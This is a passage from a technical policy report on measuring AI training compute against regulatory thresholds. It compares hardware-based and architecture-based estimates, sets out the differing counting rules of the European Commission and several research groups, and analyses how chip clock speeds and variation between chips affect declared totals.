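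This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta's utilisation figure already depends on the model's design. The comparison does confirm that Meta's chip-hours, speed and token count are consistent with each other.

### How well the methods agree in general

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold difference is within one standard deviation of the average. In 2022, Epoch AI found that the two estimates for a handful of models differed by at most a factor of 1.7, and concluded that they tend to be within a factor of two of each other.

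The comparison of 23 models also produced an R² of 0.897, so the points lie fairly close to a line. The ratio between the two estimates is more relevant to a legal threshold, because R² would be 1 even if one method always gave exactly twice the estimate of the other.

The sample probably also makes the methods look more reliable than they are. Developers that publish figures for chips, hours, parameters and tokens are likely to have kept good records, and the utilisation they publish may itself have been calculated from the model's design.

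Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator compare the average with the threshold. In the main text they recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the product), but their annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. Suppose the two estimates are 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, a factor of 1.4 apart. The geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, just below it.

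A more basic weakness of any such average is that being close to both estimates doesn't show that it is close to the true value. According to the study, when two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, their geometric mean is only about 18% from each. But if one estimate rests on a wrong input, averaging mixes that error into the good one. It would be better to find out why the estimates differ.

When only one method can be used, the recommended choice depends on the purpose. Epoch AI prefers counting operations in *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, because an outsider who starts from the chips usually has to guess the utilisation. Heim and Koessler also recommended counting operations. A year later, Erben, Heim and colleagues recommended the hardware method for regulation, but did not claim it was more accurate.

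### A tenfold gap in the Commission's own example

One of the Commission's worked examples shows how far the two methods can diverge. Model H is an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, and its developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on 80-gigabyte H100s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation of a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Model H is probably Llama 3.2 1B. That is an inference, since the Commission gives no name, but Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the model card, lists the same number of hours on the same type of chip. It also gives the exact size, 1.23 billion parameters, and says that pre-training used up to 9 trillion tokens. The simple rule then gives

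6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. The two figures would agree only if the chips had run at about 5% utilisation.

The assumed 50% may well be too high, but that is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. At 20%, the bottom of the usual range for language models, the chips would still have performed 2.6 × 10^23 operations. Long texts would raise the figure calculated from the model's design, but Meta doesn't say how many of the tokens came from them.

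Meta also trained this model in an unusual way. It removed parts of an existing model (pruning), then trained the smaller model to reproduce the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (distillation). The larger models have to process the text to make those predictions. For the 8B model alone, a forward pass over 9 trillion tokens would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice what the simple rule gives for the small model's entire training. But Meta lists 86,000 chip-hours for generating predictions in a separate column of its table, so the 370,000 hours may not include this work.

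The next model in the family, Llama 3.2 3B, has 3.21 billion parameters, so it should need 2.6 times as many operations as the 1B model on the same tokens. Yet Meta lists 460,000 hours for it, only 24% more. Most of the hours apparently had little to do with the size of the model being trained. If the additional 90,000 hours all went into the additional operations, the chips ran at about 33% utilisation for that work, which is normal. At that utilisation, training the 1B model itself would account for only about 56,000 of its 370,000 hours.

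Two models are too few to prove this, and the card doesn't state what the remaining hours were used for. They could have gone to running the larger models alongside the small one, waiting for their predictions, or other work that Meta assigned to the project. The training compute figure would be different in each case, depending on which of that work the rules count.

The Commission's general conclusion still holds. The Commission used eight models to justify the 10^23 threshold, and replacing the highest figure with what would be the lowest only lowers the median from about 1.55 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23. For this model's provider, though, the choice of method could determine whether the Commission's guidance treats the model as general-purpose. The two figures are too far apart to both be within the 30% margin the Commission allows.

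### What each method requires a developer to reveal

The simple rule uses only two numbers per training stage, but developers often regard both as trade secrets. Publishing the compute total makes it easier to work out one from the other. If a company declares 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and somebody leaks that the model has 200 billion active parameters, anyone can calculate that it trained on about 19 trillion tokens.

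| | Chips and hours | Model design |
|---|---|---|
| Basic inputs | Number and type of chips, hours, number format, utilisation | Active parameters and training tokens for each stage |
| Evidence for a closer check | Utilisation logs and measured MFU | Detailed design, text lengths, data flow between stages, formula for each stage |
| Who else may be able to confirm it | Cloud company, for chips and hours | Usually nobody outside the company |

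Erben and colleagues regard utilisation as less sensitive than the design and the data, though still possibly confidential. They propose reporting both estimates, which would let a regulator look for inconsistencies but sacrifice the confidentiality that led them to prefer the hardware method. Reporting only the two totals would protect more secrets, but in a case like Model H the regulator would learn only that the figures differ by a factor of ten. To find the reason, the regulator would need the token count, the parameter count and an account of what the chips were doing in those hours.

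## Which computation has to be counted?

Two developers could run identical projects, record every operation perfectly and still declare different totals because they count different operations. Much of the computation in a modern training project does not directly train the released model. Some of it runs other models that generate training text or grade the model's answers, and some goes into experiments that engineers abandon.

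The EU's AI Act sets its threshold in "cumulative" compute. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this covers activities meant to make the model more capable before its release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The recital leaves open whether to count compute used to generate synthetic text that is later discarded, or to train the model that generated the text.

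### Four sets of rules

Four documents from 2024 and 2025 propose rules for what to count. The European Commission's guidelines start from all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, then list exceptions. The brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, mostly lists exclusions. Erben and colleagues, advising the Commission, count computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) starts from everything the developer spends on the project.

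| Does it count? | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating non-public synthetic data | Yes, with discarded samples | No rule | No, if other models could reuse the data | Yes |
| Teacher model in distillation | Running it, but not training it | No rule | Running it, but not training it | Both |
| Reward model | Running it, but not training it | No rule | Running it, but not training it | Both |
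| Failed branches | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recomputation | No | No | No, since they measure utilisation as MFU | Yes |
| Merged models | Yes, all the combined weights | Yes, if the developer trains them further as one | Shared base once, plus each model's own training | Yes, except other people's open models |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, with the answers generated | Yes, but no rule on generating answers | Yes, with the answers generated | Yes |
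| Number format | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | No rule |
| Safety training | Yes | No exemption | Yes | No, if it only reduces risk |

Some of these entries are interpretations. For instance, the Commission exempts the compute used to train a teacher or reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run one, so its general rule presumably covers the latter.

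The Commission also uses two definitions. The broad one applies to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The narrow one applies to the threshold of around 10^23 FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, and counts only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". The narrow definition matters for Model H, the small language model that is probably Llama 3.2 1B. By the simple rule, its total is above 10^23 FLOP if running its 8B teacher counts and below it otherwise. The teacher's predictions affect every update but don't themselves change parameters, and it is unclear whether running the teacher contributes directly enough to count.

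### One project, four totals

A hypothetical project illustrates how much the total can depend on the counting rules. A developer first trains a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens but never releases it. The developer then pre-trains a second model with 100 billion active parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens, which takes 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

The teacher generates 5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the developer keeps one sample in ten for the pre-training data. The teacher also processes a trillion tokens of ordinary text so that the new model can learn to reproduce the teacher's predictions. In reinforcement learning, the new model then generates 2.5 trillion tokens of answers, a separate reward model scores them, and the developer trains the new model on a fifth of them.

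These amounts follow from the usual estimate of two operations per active parameter per token for a forward pass and six for training. The amounts for the reward model, failed branches, recomputation and safety training are assumptions. All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears as 10.

| Item | Amount | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
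|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Writing synthetic text | 2.0 | 2.0 | – | – | 2.0 |
| Training the teacher | 6.0 | – | – | – | 6.0 |
| Running the teacher for its predictions | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning: writing answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Training the reward model | 0.1 | – | – | – | 0.1 |
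| Running the reward model | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Failed branches | 1.5 | – | – | – | 1.5 |
| Recomputation | 0.8 | – | – | – | 0.8 |
| Safety training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| **Total** | 19.8 | **11.4** | **8.4** | **9.4** | **19.7** |

Even with no measurement error, the same project is below the threshold under two sets of rules and above it under the other two. The highest total is more than twice the lowest.

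The Forum's column uses a narrow reading of the Frontier Model Forum's brief, leaving out anything the brief doesn't mention. The brief treats models as separate if they weren't trained together, so the training of the teacher and the reward model is excluded on any reading. But a developer that added the synthetic text, the answers and the running of the two helper models would get 11.4, the same as under the Commission's rules. The project could therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how the developer reads the brief.

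### Synthetic data

Under the Commission's rules, the synthetic text determines whether the model crosses the threshold. The Commission counts the compute used to generate every sample from the teacher model, including the nine in ten that the developer discarded, because the developer needed all of them to find the good ones. If it counted only the samples the developer kept, the total would drop from 11.4 to 9.6.

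Discarding samples makes synthetic text expensive. If P is the size of the model in training, G the size of the model that writes the text and k the share of the text that the developer keeps, then

Operations per kept token = 2 × G ÷ k to write it, and 6 × P to train on it

If the two models are the same size, writing takes more operations than training when the developer keeps less than a third of the tokens written. In the invented project, writing takes nearly seven times as many operations as training for each token kept. If that project kept only the best 1%, a rate that Erben and colleagues mention, writing would take about 67 times as many.

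Erben and colleagues would leave all of this compute out. They argue that synthetic text is a product that any number of models can use, much like text by human authors, for which nobody counts compute. They also worry about the burden of tracking this compute. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, contains the output of 17 models, many of them closed, and no developer that trains on it could find out how much compute was used to generate the text. They add that rejection rates vary so much that the same finished sample might represent very different amounts of compute.

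The last two problems arise with data from outside, but much less with data that a developer generates itself. The developer can add up the generating model's operations without knowing how many went into any one sample. For data bought from another company, Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the market price of compute. Erben and colleagues concede that recital 111 explicitly names synthetic data generation, which makes their exclusion of it hard to reconcile with the Act.

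Fairness between developers gives them a better argument, since a rule shouldn't treat a company that generates its data differently from one that buys it. The Commission's rule avoids that distinction but creates another by exempting publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other data on the internet. If the developer in the example published its synthetic text, its total could fall to 9.4 even though it had done the same computation.

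Casper and colleagues exempt free, open resources for similar reasons. To cover this case, they suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example within six months before the new model's development began. The Commission could adopt that condition and still exempt text that came from unrelated parties.

### Teachers and reward models

The Commission's total differs from that of Casper and colleagues by 8.3 units, of which 6.0 come from training the teacher. Casper and colleagues consider a teacher an integral part of the project and argue that exempting it encourages developers to shift computation there. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, the more capable model from which V3 had learned.

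The case for the exemption is partly practical. Erben and colleagues argue that nobody can say how much of a teacher's compute ends up as capability in its student. The principles of Casper and colleagues also don't resolve how to divide a teacher's compute among several students. If the developer used its teacher for five students, it could count the full 6.0 toward each, or only a fifth of that, 1.2. With the smaller share, the invented project would total 14.9 instead of 19.7.

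Leaving out all of the teacher model's compute still seems too generous when the developer built the teacher just for this student. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, Epoch AI names distillation and reward-model training, both on the Commission's list of exceptions, as compute-intensive methods that directly affect what a model can do.

Running these helper models is less controversial, but Erben and colleagues draw a fine distinction. They apply their test to Tülu 405B, an open model whose developers used direct preference optimisation. The developers collected answers from several models, including an earlier version of Tülu, and had another model rate them. They then trained Tülu to prefer the better answer in each pair, using the earlier version's probabilities for each answer as a reference.

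The answers and ratings would be useful for other models, so Erben and colleagues leave them out. The reference probabilities are useful only for Tülu, so they count. Including them hardly changes the total, because calculating them and training on the pairs took only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for the original training. But under this test, a developer could reduce its total by having an earlier version of the model write answers in advance. Those answers don't count, whereas answers that the model writes during reinforcement learning do, because they depend on its current state.

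### Failed branches and repeated work

Three of the four documents exclude abandoned experiments from the count. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that the final model doesn't explicitly contain any information from them. The Commission considers them helpful only through the lessons people learn from them. Erben and colleagues compare those lessons to what every developer learns from earlier research.

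Casper and colleagues object that developers often train several models with different setups and release whichever does best. The rejected models then help determine which model is released, as well as teaching the developer something. The Commission counts the 90 rejected samples because they were necessary to find the best ten, and it is hard to see why nine rejected models should be treated differently. Its exception fits a small experiment that teaches engineers to choose a better learning rate, but it fits poorly when developers are choosing among finished models, and the guidelines don't distinguish between the two cases.

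A similar ambiguity affects synthetic data. The Commission counts discarded samples but exempts failed experiments in generating data if the developer discards the results. A developer that rejects an entire batch could describe it as discarded samples or as a failed experiment.

The case for excluding recomputation is stronger, because recomputation saves memory without changing the model. Casper and colleagues count it anyway because their rule covers every operation the hardware executes, including multiplications by zero. For models with sparse designs, Erben and colleagues count only operations on non-zero parameters. Counting everything is easier for an outsider, since chip records don't label which operations were repeats.

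### Merged models

Developers can combine trained models by averaging their parameters or by using several of them as the blocks of a mixture-of-experts model. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all the combined weights. It doesn't specify what to do when the models were derived from the same earlier model.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model, uses another 1.5 × 10^24 to train each of two variants from it, and then averages the variants. Adding the total training compute of both variants gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues count the base only once, which gives 9 × 10^24. This seems plainly right, since the developer trained the base only once.

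Erben and colleagues are less convincing on mixture-of-experts models. If one were built from ten existing models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, they would count only the largest single figure, 10^25, because they think the combined model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. The Commission's rule adds all ten figures, for a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues admit that developers could use their approach to hide compute, and say they would reconsider if they saw this happen.

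Casper and colleagues exempt open models that a developer downloads from others, because the models' history may be impossible to trace and anyone can get them for free. The Commission, however, counts pre-existing weights regardless of their source.

When a developer combines several models and trains the combination further as one model, the Frontier Model Forum counts all of their training compute together. It counts them separately if they only work side by side, as a chat model and a separate safety filter do.

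### Number formats and safety training

The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum, and Erben and colleagues all count every operation equally, whatever its number format. The Forum considers the number of operations the main driver of capability. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit precision is only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit precision with the same number of operations.

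Erben and colleagues depart from this for BitNet, a design that reduces each parameter to about one bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. They suggest that the usual six operations per parameter and token could fall to 0.16. They get this number by dividing six by 38.3, the factor by which BitNet reduces energy use. The result doesn't measure how many operations the chips perform, because an addition counts as an operation however little energy it uses. For the invented project, the lower coefficient would reduce the pre-training count from 8.0 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

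Safety training is the only case in which Casper and colleagues count less computation than everyone else. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers near a threshold have no reason to skip it. The Commission exempts safety testing but counts safety training, because training changes the model's parameters.

Erben and colleagues oppose an exemption for safety training because such training often also makes a model more capable, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. Casper and colleagues recognize this difficulty and would require a justification that an auditor can check. But the exemption would still depend on a developer's account of its own purposes, which is the kind of loophole Casper and colleagues want to close elsewhere. It would also make little difference if safety training is as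 small a share of total compute as in the example.

### How much can a developer ignore?

No developer can track every minor operation. The Frontier Model Forum allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out techniques that together account for less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for them.

In the invented project, everything except pre-training makes up 15% of the total of 9.4, so the developer could declare 8.0 by counting only pre-training. A developer that left out 20% could have used almost 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP and still declare less than 10^25.

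Erben and colleagues chose 20% because it is roughly the uncertainty left after averaging the two estimation methods. They add that finer distinctions matter little because thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. But leaving something out always lowers the total, whereas measurement errors can raise or lower it. Leaving it out also seems to save the developers concerned little paperwork, since they will have planned and paid for any technique that takes a tenth of a budget this large.

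### Why the disagreement is growing

These disputes over what to count had little effect on a model's total compute when pre-training took nearly all of it. But the share spent after pre-training rose from about 1% for Llama 3.1 405B to about 20% for DeepSeek-R1.

Total = pre-training ÷ (1 − share spent after pre-training)

Suppose a model's pre-training takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If later stages make up 1% of total training compute, the total is about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If they make up 20%, it is 10^25 FLOP, exactly the threshold. The model's legal status would then depend on how its developer counted the later stages.

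Reinforcement learning also leaves more room for disagreement about what to count. If the model generates ten answers for each one it is trained on, a developer whose updates took 10^24 FLOP would declare either 10^24 or 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on whether it counted the compute used to generate the answers.

Recent industry-wide figures are scarce. Erben and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published how it divided its compute, and that they would not have expected such a large share a year earlier. The 20% figure is therefore one data point from early 2025, and weak evidence of what other companies do now.

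Epoch AI finds that reasoning training often improves a model more per operation than other kinds of post-training. A rule that treats post-training as minor could therefore leave out some of the computation that contributes most to a model's capabilities, which the law is meant to identify.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere, criticised compute thresholds on these grounds before any of the European guidance existed. Her essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) mainly disputes that compute predicts risk, but part of it concerns measurement. *The Limits of Thresholds* (Cohere, 2024), a shorter paper for policymakers that draws on her essay, sets out the measurement argument.

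One of its examples is a cascade, where each model's output becomes the next one's input. Adding up the training compute of every model in the chain may greatly overstate the risk of any one of them, but counting each separately may miss what they can do together. The total is also hard to establish when several parties fine-tune an open model in turn, or when training runs on hardware owned by many participants. It was also unclear how the law would treat distillation from synthetic data. Cohere doesn't consider these problems insurmountable, and asks for clear standards on how to count training compute.

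Erben and colleagues accept the concerns are valid. They reply that the hardware-based estimate works the same way for any design or number format, and that their rules standardise the difficult cases for architecture-based estimates. They concede that someone will have to keep updating those rules as designs change.

This helps more with measuring operations than with deciding which ones belong in the total. Chip records would show the teacher's training in the invented project as clearly as the student's, but the developer would still need a rule to decide whether to add the two together. The Commission has since supplied rules for distillation, synthetic data and merging, so a European developer has far more guidance than in 2024. But Hooker's criticism still applies to the boundaries of those rules, and to any law that gives a number of operations without listing what to include.

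### Proposals for closing the gaps

Any exclusion gives developers a reason to move computation into the excluded category. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine this for fine-tuning, building on existing models and computation after release. One of the simple counting rules they propose is that the United States count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found that it measurably improved language models, by about 2%, once it reached 14.4%. They wrote this for the federal order that has since lapsed, but the EU counts fine-tuning in any case.

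Other proposals would turn the figure into an estimate of capability rather than a count of operations that anybody could check against a chip or a log. A model that learns from an existing one may need as little as a tenth of the compute to reach the same capability, and Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take that saving into account. Multiplying the Commission's total for the invented project by ten would give 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to pass the American thresholds as well. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the estimated savings come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

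They also want regulators to consider the compute a model uses after release, which none of the rules Ansari reviewed in 2026 cover. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute from a threshold for developers because it depends on later users, but would count compute spent on the same techniques during training. Generating a hundred attempts at a problem would therefore count toward a model's total if the model is learning from them, but not if it is answering a customer.

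Casper and colleagues suggest a second threshold based on spending, which would apply independently of the compute threshold. A developer that replaces machine-written data with human-written data saves compute but usually spends more, and an outside supplier's invoice is easy to audit even if the supplier won't disclose its compute. Erben and colleagues see little advantage in this. The price of computation falls by roughly a quarter each year, so a spending limit would need adjusting more often, and regulators would face a new dispute over whether salaries and experiments count towards it.

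## How do clock speeds and differences between chips affect the estimate?

A developer may estimate the number of operations from the number of chips, the hours they ran and their peak speed. The manufacturer calculates that peak for one fixed clock speed, but under heavy load a chip usually runs slower, by an amount that varies over time and between chips. An Nvidia H100 can run about a quarter slower.

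A slower clock does not affect the estimate if the developer calculated utilisation from the tokens processed during the training run itself. If the developer assumed the utilisation or took it from a short test, the declared total can be wrong by the full difference in clock speed.

### What the rated peak assumes

A chip's clock is a signal that sets the pace of its circuits, which can do a fixed amount of arithmetic on each tick. Peak performance is the arithmetic per tick multiplied by the number of ticks per second. For an H100 working in a 16-bit format, this gives

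132 × 4 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s

The chip has 132 processor blocks, according to Nvidia's slides for Hot Chips, an engineering conference. Glenn Lockwood's notes on the hardware list four tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, in each block. Each tensor core can do 512 multiply-adds per clock tick, and a multiply-add counts as two operations. The last factor is the clock speed of 1.83 GHz, or 1.83 billion ticks per second.

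Nvidia engineers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) confirm the calculation in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. They use 4,096 operations per block per tick (4 × 512 × 2) and get a peak of 989.4 × 10^12 operations per second. They also note that other parts of the H100 can run at up to 1.98 GHz. Calculating the peak with that speed gives 1,071 × 10^12, which is 8% too high.

At 1.4 GHz, the same chip can do at most

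132 × 4 × 512 × 2 × 1.4 × 10^9 ≈ 757 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is 23% below the rated peak, and such a clock speed is not unusual. When Pedersen and colleagues kept an H100 busy with one large 16-bit multiplication, its clock moved between about 1.20 and 1.56 GHz and averaged 1.352 GHz. At that average, the chip would reach only 74% of its rated peak even if its tensor cores were never idle.

The name "H100" also covers more than one product. NVIDIA's figures, halved to remove the effect of sparsity, give a peak of about 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the version built into large servers (SXM) and 757 × 10^12 for a plug-in card (PCIe). A developer that estimated its compute from an assumed utilisation would overstate it by 31% if it used the server version's peak for the cards.

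### Why the clock keeps changing

A controller in each chip raises the clock speed when the chip has spare power and lowers it when the chip reaches a limit. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) recorded this on Nvidia V100s, older chips with a power limit of 300 watts. When a large matrix multiplication began, clock speed and power rose together until power passed 300 watts. The controller then lowered the clock speed until power stayed below the limit. The chips' settings allowed up to 1.53 GHz, but on one cluster they ran at 1.30 to 1.44 GHz during the multiplications.

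Much of a busy chip's power goes into switching transistors on and off. This part is roughly proportional to

a × V² × f

where f is the clock frequency, V is the voltage and a is the share of transistors that switch on each tick. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, so the controller adjusts both together. If it lowers both by 10%, the switching power falls by about 27%, so the chip can get back under its limit without losing much speed.

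Temperature matters because some current leaks through transistors even when they aren't switching, and a hot chip leaks more. That leaves less of the power limit for arithmetic. A chip near its temperature limit also slows down to avoid overheating. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) repeated one multiplication 1,000 times and attributed 76% of the frequency changes to temperature limits set in software. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta saw training speed vary by only 1–2% with the time of day, because higher midday temperatures affected the chips' clocks.

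The data being multiplied can also change the clock speed, through the factor a. Multiplying random numbers switches many more transistors than multiplying zeros, so it can bring the chip to its power limit at a lower clock speed. A speed test that uses artificial data may therefore run faster than real training.

### Why two chips of the same model differ

Chips of the same model leave the factory with slightly different transistors. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that these differences change the clock speed a chip can reach and the current it leaks, and that the controller's adjustments then make the chips perform differently. Sinha and colleagues compared two V100s that had the same average temperature and drew nearly the same power. One ran at a median of 1.327 GHz and the other at 1.440 GHz, and their performance differed by 8%.

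Cooling contributes to the differences in speed between chips, but less than one might expect. Sinha and colleagues studied five large clusters, two cooled by air, two by water and one by mineral oil. The water-cooled clusters had a much narrower range of temperatures than the air-cooled ones, but their chips varied about as much in speed. On the three clusters with V100 chips, performance closely followed clock speed, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

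The researchers tested more than 90% of the chips in these clusters and collected over 18,800 hours of data. They ran the matrix multiplication on all five clusters and the other programs on one of them.

| Program | Variation between chips |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 5% to 9%, depending on the cluster |
| ResNet-50, an image model, trained on four chips at a time | 22% |
| ResNet-50, trained on one chip | 14% |
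| BERT, a language model, trained on four chips at a time | 8% |
| LAMMPS, a simulation of molecules | Less than 1% |
| PageRank, a program that ranks items in a network | 1% |

The last two programs spend much of their time moving data through memory, so a slower processor clock hardly delays them. They also draw too little power to force the clock down. Training a large language model involves a lot of matrix multiplication, so these differences affect it more, but it also includes waiting that doesn't depend on the clock.

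Sinha and colleagues report an average variation of 8% and a maximum of 22%. They calculate variation as the width of the range in which nearly all the chips fall, divided by the median. If speeds are normally distributed, that range covers about 5.4 standard deviations, so a variation of 8% corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5%. These figures exclude outliers, some of which were 1.5 times slower than the median chip.

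A chip that is slow in one test tends to be slow in the next. Repeated runs of the matrix multiplication on the same chip typically varied by less than half a percent on two of the clusters, but by 6% on the one with AMD chips. Eight of the ten slowest chips for matrix multiplication were also outliers when training ResNet-50. *PAL* (Jain, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses this consistency to plan which jobs should run on which chips.

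### Do newer chips behave the same way?

Newer Nvidia chips also vary. Golden and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measured more than 20,000 chips in the company's data centres, from the V100 to the H200. They ran each of several matrix multiplications on 2,944 to 6,808 chips and found differences of 1.64% to 14.04% between chips, depending on the hardware and the multiplication. They also repeated a multiplication 1,000 times on a typical chip and found variation of 0.98% to 6.46% over time.

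They also collected the average clock speeds of 286,212 H100s running at "100% utilization". The averages ranged from about 945 to 1,980 MHz. If utilization here means the share of time a chip is busy, then two equally busy chips can have clock speeds that differ by a factor of two.

*Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports a 3.8% difference between the sustained clocks of two H100 servers. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tests H100s and H200s under different power limits. Its measurements varied by less than 5% on a single chip but differed notably between chips. *GEM* (2026) finds variation in Amazon's Trainium, AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's L40 chips when they run trained language models. The same chips remained the fastest and slowest when the researchers changed the amount of work.

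There seems to be little published data on differences between chips in Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, but the peak can be calculated. For each GPU in a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues multiply 148 blocks by 8,192 operations per tick and 2.062 GHz, which gives Nvidia's stated 2,500 × 10^12 FLOP/s. They had to assume that the tensor cores run at the same maximum clock as the rest of the chip, because Nvidia hasn't published a separate figure.

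### When a slower clock makes no difference

Suppose a developer trains a model on 4,096 H100s, and the model's design and data require 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The chips could run at 1.75 GHz in a cool building or at 1.4 GHz in a hot one. For simplicity, assume that training speed is proportional to clock speed. In practice, training would slow somewhat less than the clock does, because some delays don't depend on clock speed.

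The developer measures model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) from the tokens the chips process. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI clusters, does the same. This calculation doesn't use the actual clock speed. If the chips slow down, each step takes longer and the measured MFU falls.

| | 1.75 GHz | 1.4 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 56 days | 70 days |
| Measured utilisation | 45% | 36% |
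| Estimate with measured utilisation | 8.8 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Estimate if the developer assumes 45% | 8.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

At the slower clock, the running time increases by a quarter and the utilisation falls by a fifth, so their product doesn't change (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

The measured 36% is a share of the rated peak, so it already includes the slowdown from the lower clock speed, and correcting for the clock again would count the slowdown twice. Suppose an engineer who knows that the chips ran at 1.4 GHz replaces the rated 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second with 757 × 10^12 and still multiplies by 36%. The result would be 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 23% too low. The same mistake would turn a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP into 9.2 × 10^24 and wrongly place the model below the EU threshold.

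### When the clock error enters the total

The bottom row of the table shows the estimate from a developer that doesn't measure utilisation during the run. If it tested its software for an hour on cool chips, measured 45% utilisation and used that figure for the whole 70 days, it would declare 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 8.8 × 10^24, wrongly putting the model above the EU threshold.

The estimate can also be too low. If the data centre was limiting the chips' power during the test, the developer might find 36%. If the chips then ran at 1.75 GHz for 70 days, the true total would be 1.1 × 10^25, but the developer would declare 8.8 × 10^24. An underestimate is more serious for a regulator, because the developer would have no reason to notify the regulator.

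Short tests probably overstate utilisation more often than they understate it, because the chips may not have warmed up and a test on a few chips involves less waiting than a run on thousands. Sinha and colleagues chose matrices large enough to keep each chip working until its clock speed settled, and a developer's test should last at least that long.

A forecast made before training is less sensitive to clock speed if it is based on the number of tokens rather than the length of the chip booking. Suppose the developer in the example books its chips for 56 days and expects 45% utilisation, which gives a forecast of 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the chips run at 1.4 GHz and the developer stops on day 56, training will have used only 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer instead books another two weeks and trains on all the planned data, the original forecast will be correct.

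Busy-time utilisation overstates compute at any clock speed, and it overstates it further when the chips slow down. A chip working continuously at 1.4 GHz is just as busy as one working continuously at 1.75 GHz, so the percentage is the same for both, even though the slower run takes longer. In the example, a reading of 95% would give 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP for the faster run and 2.3 × 10^25 for the slower one.

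A more precise instrument can cause a similar error. Nvidia's chips have a counter for the share of clock ticks in which the tensor cores are working. Pedersen and colleagues explain that this is a share of ticks, whereas the rated peak is a speed per second, so the reading needs a correction:

Utilisation ≈ share of ticks in use × actual clock ÷ maximum tensor-core clock

If the counter shows 50% on an H100 that averages 1.352 GHz, the utilisation is 0.5 × 1.352 ÷ 1.83, or about 37%. For 4,096 chips running for 70 days, this gives 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas the uncorrected 50% gives 1.2 × 10^25. The corrected figure still includes any repeated calculations, which the Commission excludes.

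A developer that has to guess its utilisation usually shouldn't make a separate allowance for slow clocks. The typical range of 20% to 60% for language models comes from real runs on chips whose clock speeds were already changing, so multiplying a figure from that range by 0.77 for a slow clock would count the slowdown twice.

### What averaging over thousands of chips removes

Random differences between chips largely cancel in a big cluster, since some chips are faster than average and others slower. If the differences are independent, the uncertainty in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of chips:

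Uncertainty of the average = spread between chips ÷ √N

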